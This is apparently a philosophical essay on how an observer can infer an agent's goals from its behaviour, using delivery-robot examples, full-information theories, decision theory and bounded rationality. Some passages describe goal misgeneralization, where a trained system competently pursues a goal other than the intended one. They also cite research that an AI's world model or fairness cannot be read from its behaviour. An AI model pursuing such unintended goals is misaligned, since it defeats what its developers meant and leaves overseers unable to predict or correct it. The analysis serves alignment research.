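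For Butlin, a system is an agent if its actions come from learning that is sensitive to their consequences. It has a goal because we can explain the whole system's behaviour by how its actions tend to raise reward over a series of steps. Language models trained only to predict the next word don't qualify, because their predictions during training don't affect the text they see next. Developers now routinely add reinforcement learning afterwards, which gives a model a different training history. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, one of Butlin's examples.

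Butlin's account is a problem for any test based on what an agent would do. Engineers could use supervised learning to train a second network to copy every move of the delivery robot. Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, even if it would act exactly as the original does in every situation. He also accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. His account identifies which systems have goals, but it gives the same standard of success for all of them, greater reward. He says he is not trying to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act for a goal rather than from habit.

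The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes a system's design objectives, which are what selection or design made it do well at, from the goals it has itself. Insects help to run complicated societies without understanding what their actions achieve, and Ngo thinks game-playing systems trained by reinforcement learning are probably similar. Conversely, some people try to influence the world centuries from now, although evolution never significantly favoured ancestors who cared about such distant times. Ngo thinks that having goals of one's own requires further abilities, which come in degrees, including considering many possible plans, choosing between them by their outcomes, and changing plan as circumstances change. A system could therefore meet Butlin's conditions and have no goal of its own in Ngo's sense, or have one that differs from its training objective.

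### The dilemma for trained systems

Suppose engineers train the delivery robot in a simulated town, rewarding it for bringing flour to the bakery, which has the only green door. The robot learns to drive to green doors. In the real town the bakery's door is red, and the robot drives smoothly to a launderette with a green one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines such cases as those where a system in a new setting keeps the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits a different goal.

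If training determines what counts as working properly, the robot at the launderette is malfunctioning, because training favoured its weights for getting flour to the bakery. A robot that worked properly would deliver the flour, so by this test its goal is delivery. The result would be the same if the robot had learned to follow red vans, or had learned nothing at all. An observer could reach it by reading the training code, without watching the robot.

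Even then, the history of training may not single out one goal. In the simulated town, driving to the green door and driving to the bakery earned the same reward, as with Fodor's flies. On a theory like Millikan's, the goal would be the bakery, because delivery explains why the behaviour earned reward. On a theory like Neander's, it would be the green door if green was all the robot's vision could detect. But to apply Neander's theory, an observer would first have to find out what the network responds to.

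The alternative is to define working properly by the mechanism the robot has learned. The robot is then working properly when it heads for green doors, and malfunctioning if a loose camera makes it miss one. This gives the right answer about the launderette, but an observer can apply the test only after finding the mechanism and learning that it is for reaching green doors, and by then the test is unnecessary. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complete knowledge of a system's algorithms and surroundings, and a complete theory of what gives mental states their content, should be enough to determine what the system believes and wants. Nobody can have all of that knowledge, though partial theories for particular systems seem possible.

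One solution is to apply the standard only to parts whose job is the same whatever the goal. A robot's camera should register colours correctly and its steering rack should follow commands, wherever the robot is going. People judge Dennis Stampe's nervous tennis player in the same way, because her nerves interfere with her serve whether she is playing to win or just for exercise. This approach works well for a machine that engineers built from separate parts. It is harder to apply to a trained network, because training can shape the whole network at once for a single reward, without labelling the parts.

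Some trained systems predict outcomes and evaluate them in separate parts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using one learned model of what its actions lead to and another of how good the results are. If the first model is poor, the system acts incompetently, and improving that model is likely to help. If the second is biased, improving the first may make matters worse, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. An observer who could examine the two models separately could treat errors in the first as malfunctions without making any claim about the goal. But many systems have no visible division of this kind.

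Researchers could instead use behaviour to test Barandiaran and Rama's conditions. They could block the road to the launderette, or repaint its door while the robot is on its way. If the robot finds another route to the green door, and changes course when the green disappears, then green doors are a better guess at its goal than bakeries, whatever its training rewarded. Barandiaran and Rama would not call this a goal unless the outcome mattered to the robot's own organisation, and they think machines typically face no consequences for failing at a designer's goal. Someone who rejects that requirement can still use their conditions as evidence. But a robot that fails to find another route may have a different goal or may just be bad at finding routes.

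A more modest standard would avoid the dilemma by counting a trained system as working properly when its hardware runs the finished network as its weights specify. A corrupted memory chip or a cracked lens is then a malfunction, but nothing the network learned is. An engineer can check whether a system meets this standard without knowing its goal. The robot at the launderette meets it, and so does a robot that has learned to stall at every roundabout. To decide whether the second robot stalls by mistake or on purpose, an observer has to consider what it knows and how well it plans.

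## What the agent is assumed to know

A robot that stalls at every roundabout may have a map that shows roundabouts as dead ends. Anyone with a correct map can see that it should have driven on, but stopping makes sense given its own map. Whether the stall counts as a mistake depends on whose information an observer uses to judge it.

An observer who judges by the truth asks where the robot would go if someone corrected its map, and doesn't need to know what the map contains. An observer who judges by the robot's own beliefs asks whether its actual route makes sense given its map, including any mistakes. This observer has to find out what the map contains, and may have to work out both the map and the goal from the same few turns.

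### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers have worked out the idea of judging by the truth in most detail for people. On full-information accounts, what is good for someone, or rational for them to desire, is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. These accounts rely on the same kind of hypothetical question, though they are about a person's good rather than the goals behind their actions.

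Richard Brandt's 1979 version uses a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* describes it as repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind at the right moments, with no rewards, value-laden language or prestigious adviser to sway the result. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure or arise from it, and irrational if it would disappear. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater may know all the dangers and still want to eat, and Brandt's test would then count the desire as rational.

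Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an actual person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and perfect skill in choosing means to his ends. He calls this idealised person A+. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

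This works well as a way of finding out what Lonnie is after, because he wants to settle his stomach and full information corrects his mistake about how to do it. But information can also change a person's ends, and Brandt meant his procedure to do so. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes an imaginary case in which learning all the facts about snails would give people an ultimate desire to count blades of grass. If we then saw a fully informed person counting grass, we would learn nothing about what that person had wanted before. The post would allow only changes that the new facts make rational, but reports that Railton also accepted changes that information merely causes.

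*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* points out that if A's ultimate desires stay fixed, it is unclear what A+ adds, because he would just choose whatever best serves the ends A already has. Railton says that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, and that Lonnie-Plus would want them because of those facts. Lonnie-Plus's wants are then evidence of what is good for Lonnie, but they don't make it good. Similarly, what the robot would do with a corrected map may be good evidence of its goal without giving it that goal. Zhuang (2025) argues that, for interests that don't depend on any others, Railton's analysis either has trouble explaining why they should matter to the person or is circular.

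### When information removes the goal

Giving an agent information can also remove the goal that an observer is trying to infer. This is an instance of the conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope described in 1978. Philosophers often define a property by what a thing would do in certain circumstances. Suikkanen explains in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* that such a definition fails when putting the thing in those circumstances changes whether it has the property. For example, suppose that being red means that a thing would look red to normal observers in good light. A shy chameleon that sits green on a leaf but blushes red whenever anyone looks at it would then count as red even while it is alone and green.

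The same problem arises when the goal is to find something out. Suppose a robot's goal is to learn whether Mill Lane is open. Every morning it drives to the lane, looks, and comes back. If someone told it everything about the town, it would stay in the depot. If we inferred its goal from what it would do with that knowledge, we would conclude that it had no interest in Mill Lane.

Railton noticed that A+ wants no more information for himself, because he already has all of it, but might well want more if he were in A's place. Railton therefore asks what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances. He concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his present desires. He compares this to a measurement that disturbs what it measures, and notes that even asking people about their preferences can change those preferences.

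*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* gives a counterexample to this repair. A's strongest desire is that his mind never decline, and he would rather die than become stupider than he was. A+ shares this desire, but being in A's condition would be an enormous decline for him, so he would want to die if he were in A's place. A's own mind has not declined, so he has no such reason to die.

Liz Harman suggested treating the desire as about A's actual intelligence, so that A+ wants only to be no stupider than A. The post's writer prefers to have A+ suppose that he is A, and always has been, and then say what he wants. A commenter doubted that A+ could both use his extra knowledge and suppose that he lacks it. The writer replied that A+ could reason from the facts while ignoring that he knows them.

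These repairs turn the informed agent into an adviser to its uninformed self. Suikkanen discusses a version by Michael Smith, with the example of a losing squash player who would hit his opponent if he tried to shake hands. A fully rational version of him could shake hands calmly, but would advise the actual player to walk away. Suikkanen notes that this doesn't help with the chameleon, since no fully rational chameleon exists to give advice. Most robots can't give advice either. If we corrected every entry on the robot's map except the one for Mill Lane, it would drive there to look, but to know which entry to leave uncorrected, we would already have to know what the robot wants to find out.

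Judging the robot by its own beliefs avoids this problem, because the robot still doesn't know about Mill Lane. Treating its beliefs as true, as Stalnaker does, usually works too, because the robot has no belief about the lane to treat as true. But another robot, whose goal is to find errors in its map, may believe each entry and also believe that at least one is wrong. Those beliefs can't all be true, but we can still ask whether the robot's actions make sense given what it believes.

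### Trading beliefs against goals

The cost of using the agent's own beliefs is that its beliefs and goals have to be inferred together, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Suppose a robot can take its flour to the bakery or the restaurant, and either may be shut. It compares them by multiplying the probability that each is open by the value of delivering there:

expected value = P(open) × value of delivery

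Suppose a robot values a delivery to the bakery at 5 and one to the restaurant at 10. It thinks the bakery is open with probability 0.8 and the restaurant with probability 0.3, so the expected values are 4 and 3. A second robot values both deliveries at 5 but thinks the restaurant is open with probability 0.6, so its expected values are also 4 and 3. Both robots will prefer to go to the bakery. Under noisy rationality they will sometimes go to the restaurant instead, and they will do so at the same rate as each other for any β they share. We therefore can't tell from any number of these choices that the first robot values the restaurant delivery more than the bakery delivery.

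If both robots learned that both places were open, the first would prefer the restaurant and the second would be indifferent. We could then tell them apart, but only if we knew that both had received the information and believed it.

More observation doesn't help distinguish a false belief from a goal if the agent's belief stays the same. An observer watching the robot whose faulty map sends it past the same corner on every trip might initially think a wrong map ten times as likely as a wish to pass the corner. If both would make the detour equally probable, each trip leaves that ratio unchanged, so the observer still thinks a wrong map ten times as likely after a hundred trips. An observer who started with the opposite odds would keep them too.

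If an agent could believe anything, almost any behaviour would fit almost any goal. For example, a robot that drives flour into a canal may be trying to deliver it, if it believes that the canal is a road. To narrow down the agent's goal, an observer must assume something about how the agent's beliefs relate to the world.

### A well-informed agent can still be unpredictable

An agent with enough experience could reasonably be expected to know the effects of its actions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make this assumption precise and work out how much it lets an observer predict. They describe an agent's world model, its representation of how its surroundings work, as a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from other variables and hidden factors. An intervention replaces one of these rules with a fixed value.

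An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision d, its world model gives the observable variables V the same probabilities that they really have there:

P̂(V | d) = P(V | d)

P̂ is the probability in the agent's world model, and P is the real probability when the agent takes decision d. A grounded agent is right about what follows each of its decisions in the environment it knows, but it may be wrong about why.

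Suppose the environment then changes. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a given situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision. To rule out a decision d*, the observer needs another decision d that looks better to the agent under every world model that fits the observations:

min [ E(Y | d) − E(Y | d*) ] > 0

Y is the outcome the agent tries to maximise, and E(Y | d) is how much of it the agent expects from decision d after the change. The minimum is over all world models that fit. An agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

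The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and wants as many patients as possible to do well. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart directly. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and also affects the outcome. The AI has learned exactly how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment. Doctors then consider using it for patients who also take a drug that sets blood pressure to level 1. The table shows whether each type does well under treatment 0 and treatment 1, in that order, according to two possible world models.

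| Patient type | Blood pressure before the drug | Before the drug, both models | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |

Before the drug, the two models make all the same predictions, so they fit the observations equally well. With the drug, treatment 1 helps 80% of patients under model A, and treatment 0 helps 20%. Under model B, treatment 1 helps 40% and treatment 0 helps 80%. The AI will choose treatment 1 if it has learned model A and treatment 0 if it has learned model B, but its past behaviour doesn't show which it has learned.

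The observations limit how much better one treatment can be than the other. Types 1 and 4 already had blood pressure at level 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 helps both of these types and treatment 0 helps only one, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2 across all patients. The other three types make up 0.6 of the patients, and nobody has seen how they respond at level 1. If treatment 0 helps all of them and treatment 1 helps none, the advantage of treatment 1 is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, as in model B. In the opposite case, the advantage of treatment 0 is −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. Each treatment's lowest possible advantage is below zero, so the observer can't rule out either one.

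An observer can predict more when the new conditions resemble the old ones. Suppose 90% of patients already had blood pressure at level 1, and treatment 1 helped all of them while treatment 0 helped none. Even if the remaining 10% responded in the opposite way, treatment 1 would be ahead by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. Watching an agent that is grounded in several environments can also narrow the possibilities. But if the agent knows only that something about blood pressure will change, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

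This result assumes that the AI always chooses what it expects to be best, and that the observer can see the outcome it is trying to maximise. Even someone who knew the AI's goal and could rely on its planning couldn't predict its choice. Inferring the goal from the choice is harder still. If the AI chose treatment 0 because it had learned model B, an observer who thought its world model was model A might wrongly conclude that it didn't want patients to do well.

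Bellot and colleagues also relax these assumptions. If the AI notices a difference between two decisions only when it exceeds some threshold, the minimum has to exceed that threshold too. If the AI's probabilities may be slightly wrong, the two bounds in their example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They also consider an AI that maximises its own notion of health instead of the measured one. If it counts at least 90% of the patients who measurably do well as healthy, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing connects the two notions, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observations give no information about what the AI will choose.

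The same problem applies to judgments about intentions. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can't show whether an AI believes its decisions are fair. They count a decision as fair if the person affected could expect the same outcome if they belonged to another group. Whatever behaviour we observe, it fits some world models in which the decisions are fair and others in which they are not.

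### Decoding beliefs from inside a model

If an agent's behaviour doesn't show what its world model is, researchers can try to read the world model from the agent's internal states. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the language model a text drawing of a square grid that showed walls, its own position and a goal, which it had to reach in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from fully open to maze-like. The language model chose the best move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest.

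A wrong move could come from a wrong belief about the grid. To check, Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it began to reason about its move. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to read from these numbers whether each square held a wall, the goal, the agent or nothing. The probe classified around 70% of squares correctly. Its maps were blurred and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. But even on the largest grids, its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average, although it was worse at finding walls.

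The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true grid were right on the decoded map. This share ranged from 37.4% in the most maze-like grids to 88.4% in fairly open ones. They conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures comes from inaccurate beliefs about the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal.

This conclusion depends on how often a wrong move would be best on the map by chance, which Arghal and colleagues do not report. In a maze without loops, one of the four moves is best and three are wrong. If the probe made errors unrelated to the model's beliefs, and an error turned one of those three at random into the best move on the map, it would match the model's wrong move a third of the time. On that rough estimate, 37.4% is not much better than chance. In a corridor, where the model can only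 go forward or back, almost any error that changed the best move would make the model's wrong move look right. A better comparison would add random errors of the same size to the maps and count how many wrong moves became right.

The appendix also reports the opposite figure. On the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the true grid, and on the largest, 61.1% were. These shares should have been small if the model were acting on the decoded map. On the smallest grids, these figures imply that about 1.3% of all moves were right only on the map, while 8.6% were right only in the true grid. On the largest, the shares were almost equal, at 12.8% and 13.1%. The true grid therefore explains the model's moves much better than the decoded map does on small grids, and about equally well on large ones.

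In grids with no inner walls, the model never made a wrong move, yet 5.4% of its moves were wrong on the map the probe decoded. Either the probe misread the model's beliefs, or the model corrected them while reasoning, since it could still see the full grid in its prompt. Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing one square each for the goal and the agent discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the true grid did. But if a move counts as right when it suits any candidate, adding candidates can only raise the score.

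A probe can also find information that a model doesn't use. To test whether the model used the maps, the researchers replaced some of its activations with activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that a different move was best. Replacing them in a single layer changed none of the model's moves in 456 attempts, even in the layer from which the researchers had decoded the maps. Replacing them in all layers at once did change its moves. The model's choice therefore depends on information about the grid, but these tests don't show that it depends on the map that the probe reads.

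Another of their experiments shows why a reliable way to read beliefs would be useful. They put a key in grids with no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. It may have falsely believed that it would need the key, or it may have tended to collect keys for their own sake. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which could explain either. A decoded map that shows the key in the right place doesn't tell us which explanation is right, because the model could know where the key is and still be wrong about what it is for.

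## Why good planning is hard to define in general

A delivery robot with working steering and a correct map can still choose a bad route. To learn its goal, an observer has to ask where it would go if it also planned well, which requires a standard of good planning. An observer who tests candidate goals one by one must still decide how good a plan has to be, and different standards lead the observer to infer different goals from the same behaviour. Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, calls rationality one of the most central concepts in cognitive science and one of the least well defined.

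Planning well could mean choosing the option with the highest expected utility, or doing the best that limited computing power allows. It could also mean planning as competently as agents of that kind normally do, or making a plan that would succeed.

### The highest expected utility

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian call an agent perfectly rational if it always maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Such an agent doesn't have to know everything, because it uses its own probabilities, but it must instantly work out what follows from what it knows. No real agent can do that outside trivial environments. A chess program could find the best move by searching every continuation to the end of the game, but the search might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

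An observer who assumes that an agent plans perfectly will conclude that it intended its mistakes. Suppose a beginner at chess moves her queen to a square where a pawn can capture it. She can see the board and knows the rules, and together these imply that the move is bad. A perfect planner with the same information would make the move only if it wanted to lose the queen, and probably the game. The blog post *Goal-directedness* describes the same problem with a program that loses to a stronger opponent more often than it wins. "It is trying to lose" may explain its games better than "it is trying to win".

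Noisy rationality allows for slips, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the beginner has two options at each turn, and a move's value for losing is the negative of its value for winning. She makes twenty sound moves, each 0.2 units better for winning than the alternative, and then one blunder that is 5 units worse. With β = 1, her moves multiply the odds that she wants to win rather than lose by e^(20 × 0.2 − 5), or about 0.37. An observer who started with even odds would think she probably wants to lose. The blunder outweighs the twenty sound moves because the rule assigns a very low probability to very bad mistakes, which are common among beginners.

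A defender of this standard could reply that the move was the best one given her false belief that her queen was safe. That reply is consistent with her wanting to win, but it could be given for every error of reasoning. If the robot adds up distances wrongly, it falsely believes that its route is the shortest. No agent could then fail the planning condition, because every planning failure would count as a false belief.

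These beliefs would also be odd, because the agent already has the information that refutes them. All real thinkers are in this position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of someone who wants to check that 140 logically independent beliefs are consistent. There are 2¹⁴⁰ combinations to check, which would take an extremely fast computer 20 billion years.

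### Newcomb's problem

Even unlimited computing power wouldn't settle which action is best, because philosophers disagree about how to calculate expected utility. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

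Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the action:

closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it can cause. The agent's choice can't change whether the $1,000,000 is already in the closed box. If p is the probability that it is, taking only the closed box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

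The two theories therefore recommend opposite actions to an agent that wants money. They also recommend opposite actions to one that has to choose but wants as little money as possible:

| Goal | Evidential theory | Causal theory |
|---|---|---|
| As much money as possible | Closed box only | Both boxes |
| As little money as possible | Both boxes | Closed box only |

Suppose an agent takes only the closed box. An observer who thinks that good planners follow the evidential theory will infer that the agent wants money, while one who thinks they follow the causal theory will infer that it wants to avoid money. The observers will disagree in this way whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, because the evidential theory then favours taking only the closed box.

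Most choices involve no predictor, and the theories agree about those. An observer who has seen the agent pick up every banknote it passes has good reason to think that it wants money, and can then use the boxes to find out which theory it follows. But this assumes that the agent has the same goal when it faces the boxes as when it picks up banknotes.

### The best that limited resources allow

In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed replacing perfect rationality with a kind that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, many different accounts have since taken up the task he first set. Simon himself suggested that agents often take the first option that is good enough.

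Russell and Subramanian give a more exact standard, bounded optimality. An agent meets it if it runs the best program that its machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that machine M can run

**E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the average utility that program l achieves in them on machine M. The definition ranks whole programs instead of single decisions because working out how long to think about each decision also takes time. For chess on a computer with eight megabytes of memory, the number of possible programs is enormous but finite, so at least one must have the best expected results, though nobody knows which.

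Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the idea to people. A resource-rational person uses the mental strategy that best balances results against effort. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) defines this balance as the expected utility of the result minus the expected cost of the time and mental resources used to reach it. By this standard, the chess beginner may be planning well, because even her best strategy will sometimes lose a queen if she can only glance at the most obvious replies in the time she has.

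The standard depends on which environments are in the set. If the set contains only one town on one morning, the robot's best program is a stored list of turns that ends at the bakery, which involves no planning. In a larger set, a program that never checks for closed roads may be the best one if roads rarely close, but a poor one if they often do. So an observer who sees the robot drive up to a barrier can't tell from that alone whether it planned badly.

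Whether an agent plans well also depends on how much time it has to think. In an example from Russell and Subramanian, an agent has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a deadline of six seconds, the best program runs the five-second procedure. With eight seconds, running only that procedure is a poor choice, because the agent has time to run the seven-second one.

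Good planning is hard to define for goal inference because the goal determines how much time spent thinking matters. Russell and Subramanian include deadlines in the utility function, which they regard as external to the agent, a description of the problem its designer wants to solve. An observer trying to infer the utility function doesn't know it in advance. Suppose a quick search takes a robot one second and finds a route worth 8, while a thorough search takes six seconds and finds a route worth 10. The quick search is better if each second of delay reduces the value by more than 0.4. A robot that always uses the quick search may be planning well for a cargo that melts, such as ice cream, or planning badly for one that keeps, such as flour. The observer can still test goals one at a time, but each goal must specify how much delay reduces the value, and a goal with a large penalty for delay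 can then make a lack of skill look like good planning.

Lieder and Griffiths point out that bounded optimality is attainable by definition, but agents may still fall short of it. They assume that agents attain it in order to narrow down the infinitely many mental mechanisms that could produce any given behaviour. The assumption has some support for people, since evolution and learning have had a long time to improve human thinking. It has much less support for a route-finding program written in an afternoon.

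### A planner that looks two steps ahead

Suppose the robot stands at a junction. A prize worth 3 to it lies two steps down the left road, and a prize worth 10 lies four steps down the right road. The robot can collect only one, and there is no penalty for taking more steps. Its route-finder looks two steps ahead and counts anything further away as 0, so it compares 3 with 0 and turns left.

An observer who assumes perfect planning infers that the robot prefers the prize on the left. But this robot would turn left whether the other prize was worth 1 or 10, so an observer who knows how far the robot searches infers only that it values the nearer prize.

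The difference is almost as large when choices are noisy. Suppose an observer starts with two equally likely possibilities: the left prize is worth 3 and the right one 10, or the reverse. With β = 1, an observer who assumes perfect planning raises the probability that the robot prefers the left prize from 0.5 to 0.999, while one who assumes a two-step search raises it to only 0.51.

A perfect but very impatient planner would also turn left. If a prize loses half its value to the robot for every step it is away, the left-hand prize is worth 0.75 and the right-hand prize 0.625. The observer could tell the two explanations apart by raising the value of the right-hand prize to 1,000. The impatient robot would then turn right, while the two-step planner would still turn left. The observer would need to know what the robot would value at 1,000, which is easier with a prize whose amount can vary.

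*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates limited search with an agent in a maze. The agent goes to a blue star when it is the only star, and to an orange star when both are available. When the orange star is harder to find, though no further away, the agent goes to the blue one. No assignment of values to the stars makes all three choices optimal, but a limit on how far the agent searches explains them.

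Jacob and colleagues tested whether an observer could infer how far ahead an agent plans together with its goal. They simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits, each with its own value. A model that inferred each agent's search depth predicted 44% of their moves in new positions, compared with 20% for a model that treated all errors as noise. It recovered the depths almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to wrong estimates of the exits' values. Some of those errors must also arise because the agents chose partly at random. The test was easy, since the agents planned just as the model assumed apart from the depth, but the model still did not recover their goals exactly.

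An agent's short-sightedness can even help an observer who knows about it to infer the agent's goals. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares simulated drivers with four different reward functions as they merge into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, but those who planned three or five steps ahead behaved in two clearly different ways, so their behaviour revealed more about their rewards.

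People plan further ahead at some times than at others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted a model in which planning depth changes from moment to moment and rewards beyond that depth count only through a learned estimate. In a simulated road-crossing task with 52 participants, it predicted 64.7% of their actions, compared with 54.9% for a standard model that plans over the full horizon. In an overtaking task with 47 participants, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. There was no independent measure of what the participants wanted, so the better predictions of their actions don't show that the inferred goals were more accurate.

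### What is normal for agents of its kind

Observers usually judge people by a less exact standard, the ordinary competence of a person in the same position. Cherniak's minimal rationality is one way to develop this idea. It sets a minimum for reasoning, whereas bounded optimality is defined by the best achievable. Under minimal rationality, an agent must draw some of the conclusions and take some of the actions that its beliefs and desires call for, but not necessarily all of them.

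What an agent must manage depends on what agents like it find easy. George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and later estimates go as low as four, so we don't expect a chess player to keep twenty variations in mind. The details of these limits matter, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. If experiments showed that people couldn't check even twelve beliefs for consistency, rationality might not require them to.

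This standard works well for the blunder. Losing a queen to a pawn is normal for a beginner, so an observer can infer little from it about what she wants. A grandmaster who did the same against a child probably meant to. But the observer has to put the player in the right group first. The beginner is also a chess player and a human being, and each group has a different norm.

We have no norm for how well a new kind of agent plans. The delivery robot may instantly find the shortest route through ten thousand streets but never check whether the bakery is open. A person who could find that route so quickly would be unlikely to overlook the opening hours, so if we judged the robot by human norms, we would wrongly infer that it intended to arrive when the bakery was closed.

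Engineers could establish a norm by giving many robots of the same model a destination and recording how often they get there. The success rate measures skill only if the robots adopt the destinations they are given, which is again a claim about their goals. A norm can also hide a shared fault. If every robot of this model stalls at roundabouts, stalling is normal, and an observer who equates normal with competent will look for a goal that stalling serves.

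### A plan that would succeed

Calling a plan good if it would achieve the goal may be simpler, but it confuses good planning with luck. Suppose one robot picks a road at random and happens to reach the bakery, while another takes the road that is clear on 95 days out of 100 and finds it blocked by a burst water main. By this standard, the first robot planned well and the second planned badly.

Lawyers separate purpose from success for similar reasons. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives the example of an assassin who hits his victim after firing from so far away that he knew he would probably miss. He intended to kill his victim, even though his plan was poor. If intention required a good chance of success, people could go unpunished for crimes they attempted with little chance of succeeding.

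If planning well means succeeding, an observer also cannot recognise failure. The robot at the locked door is standing there without having made its delivery, so the observer would have to rule out delivery as its goal. Barandiaran and Rama rejected end states as goals for the same reason.

Someone trying to infer an agent's goal can't fix the goal first and then ask about success. The law can do this with side effects because the court starts from a purpose. Ashton quotes a definition from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. Under this definition, a person intends a side effect if he knows it would ordinarily occur if he succeeded in his purpose. If a man bombs an aircraft to collect insurance, the court takes the explosion as his purpose, so he intends the passengers' deaths even if the bomb is unlikely to go off.

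Defining a good plan as one that would usually succeed keeps luck from affecting whether a plan counts as good. But "usually" refers to a range of circumstances, some more probable than others, and weighting success by their probability brings back expected utility.

### Raising and lowering the standard

An observer can raise the standard of planning by imagining the agent without some of its limits, or lower it by accepting more of them. If the standard is raised far enough, the ideal agent no longer resembles the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a thinker who sees every conclusion immediately reasons at all, or even counts as an agent. Perfect planning can also remove the agent's goal, much as full information can. A beginner who plays a game for practice or suspense might have no reason to play if she could suddenly see to the end of every game.

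To infer a goal from a real agent's behaviour, an observer needs to know how the agent's planning departs from the ideal, and a definition of ideal planning doesn't include that. The usual defence of starting from the ideal is that physicists do the same, for example when they study motion without friction. But to predict how a real sledge will move, a physicist also needs to know the size of the frictional force.

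It is also unclear which of an agent's limits to remove. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes Alice, who sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. She gives much more weight to immediate rewards. Someone like her would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

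Alice failed to foresee that she would give in. If we correct only that, we get someone like Beth, who takes a longer route to avoid the shop. If we also remove the extra weight she gives to immediate rewards, we get someone who walks straight past the doughnuts. But if that extra weight is part of what she wants, eating the doughnut wasn't a failure, though setting off for the café was.

The choice affects what an observer infers. When an agent picked the doughnut shop on two out of three visits, Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a model without this kind of inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred the doughnuts.

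Lowering the standard too far creates the opposite problem, because every action then counts as well planned and no behaviour is evidence against any goal. Bounded optimality compares an agent's program with the others that its machine could run. As we count more of the agent's peculiarities as part of the machine, fewer programs remain for comparison. Eventually only the agent's own program is left, which is then trivially the best for every utility function. This argument is informal, but it resembles the proof that we can't separate an agent's planner from its reward function using behaviour alone.

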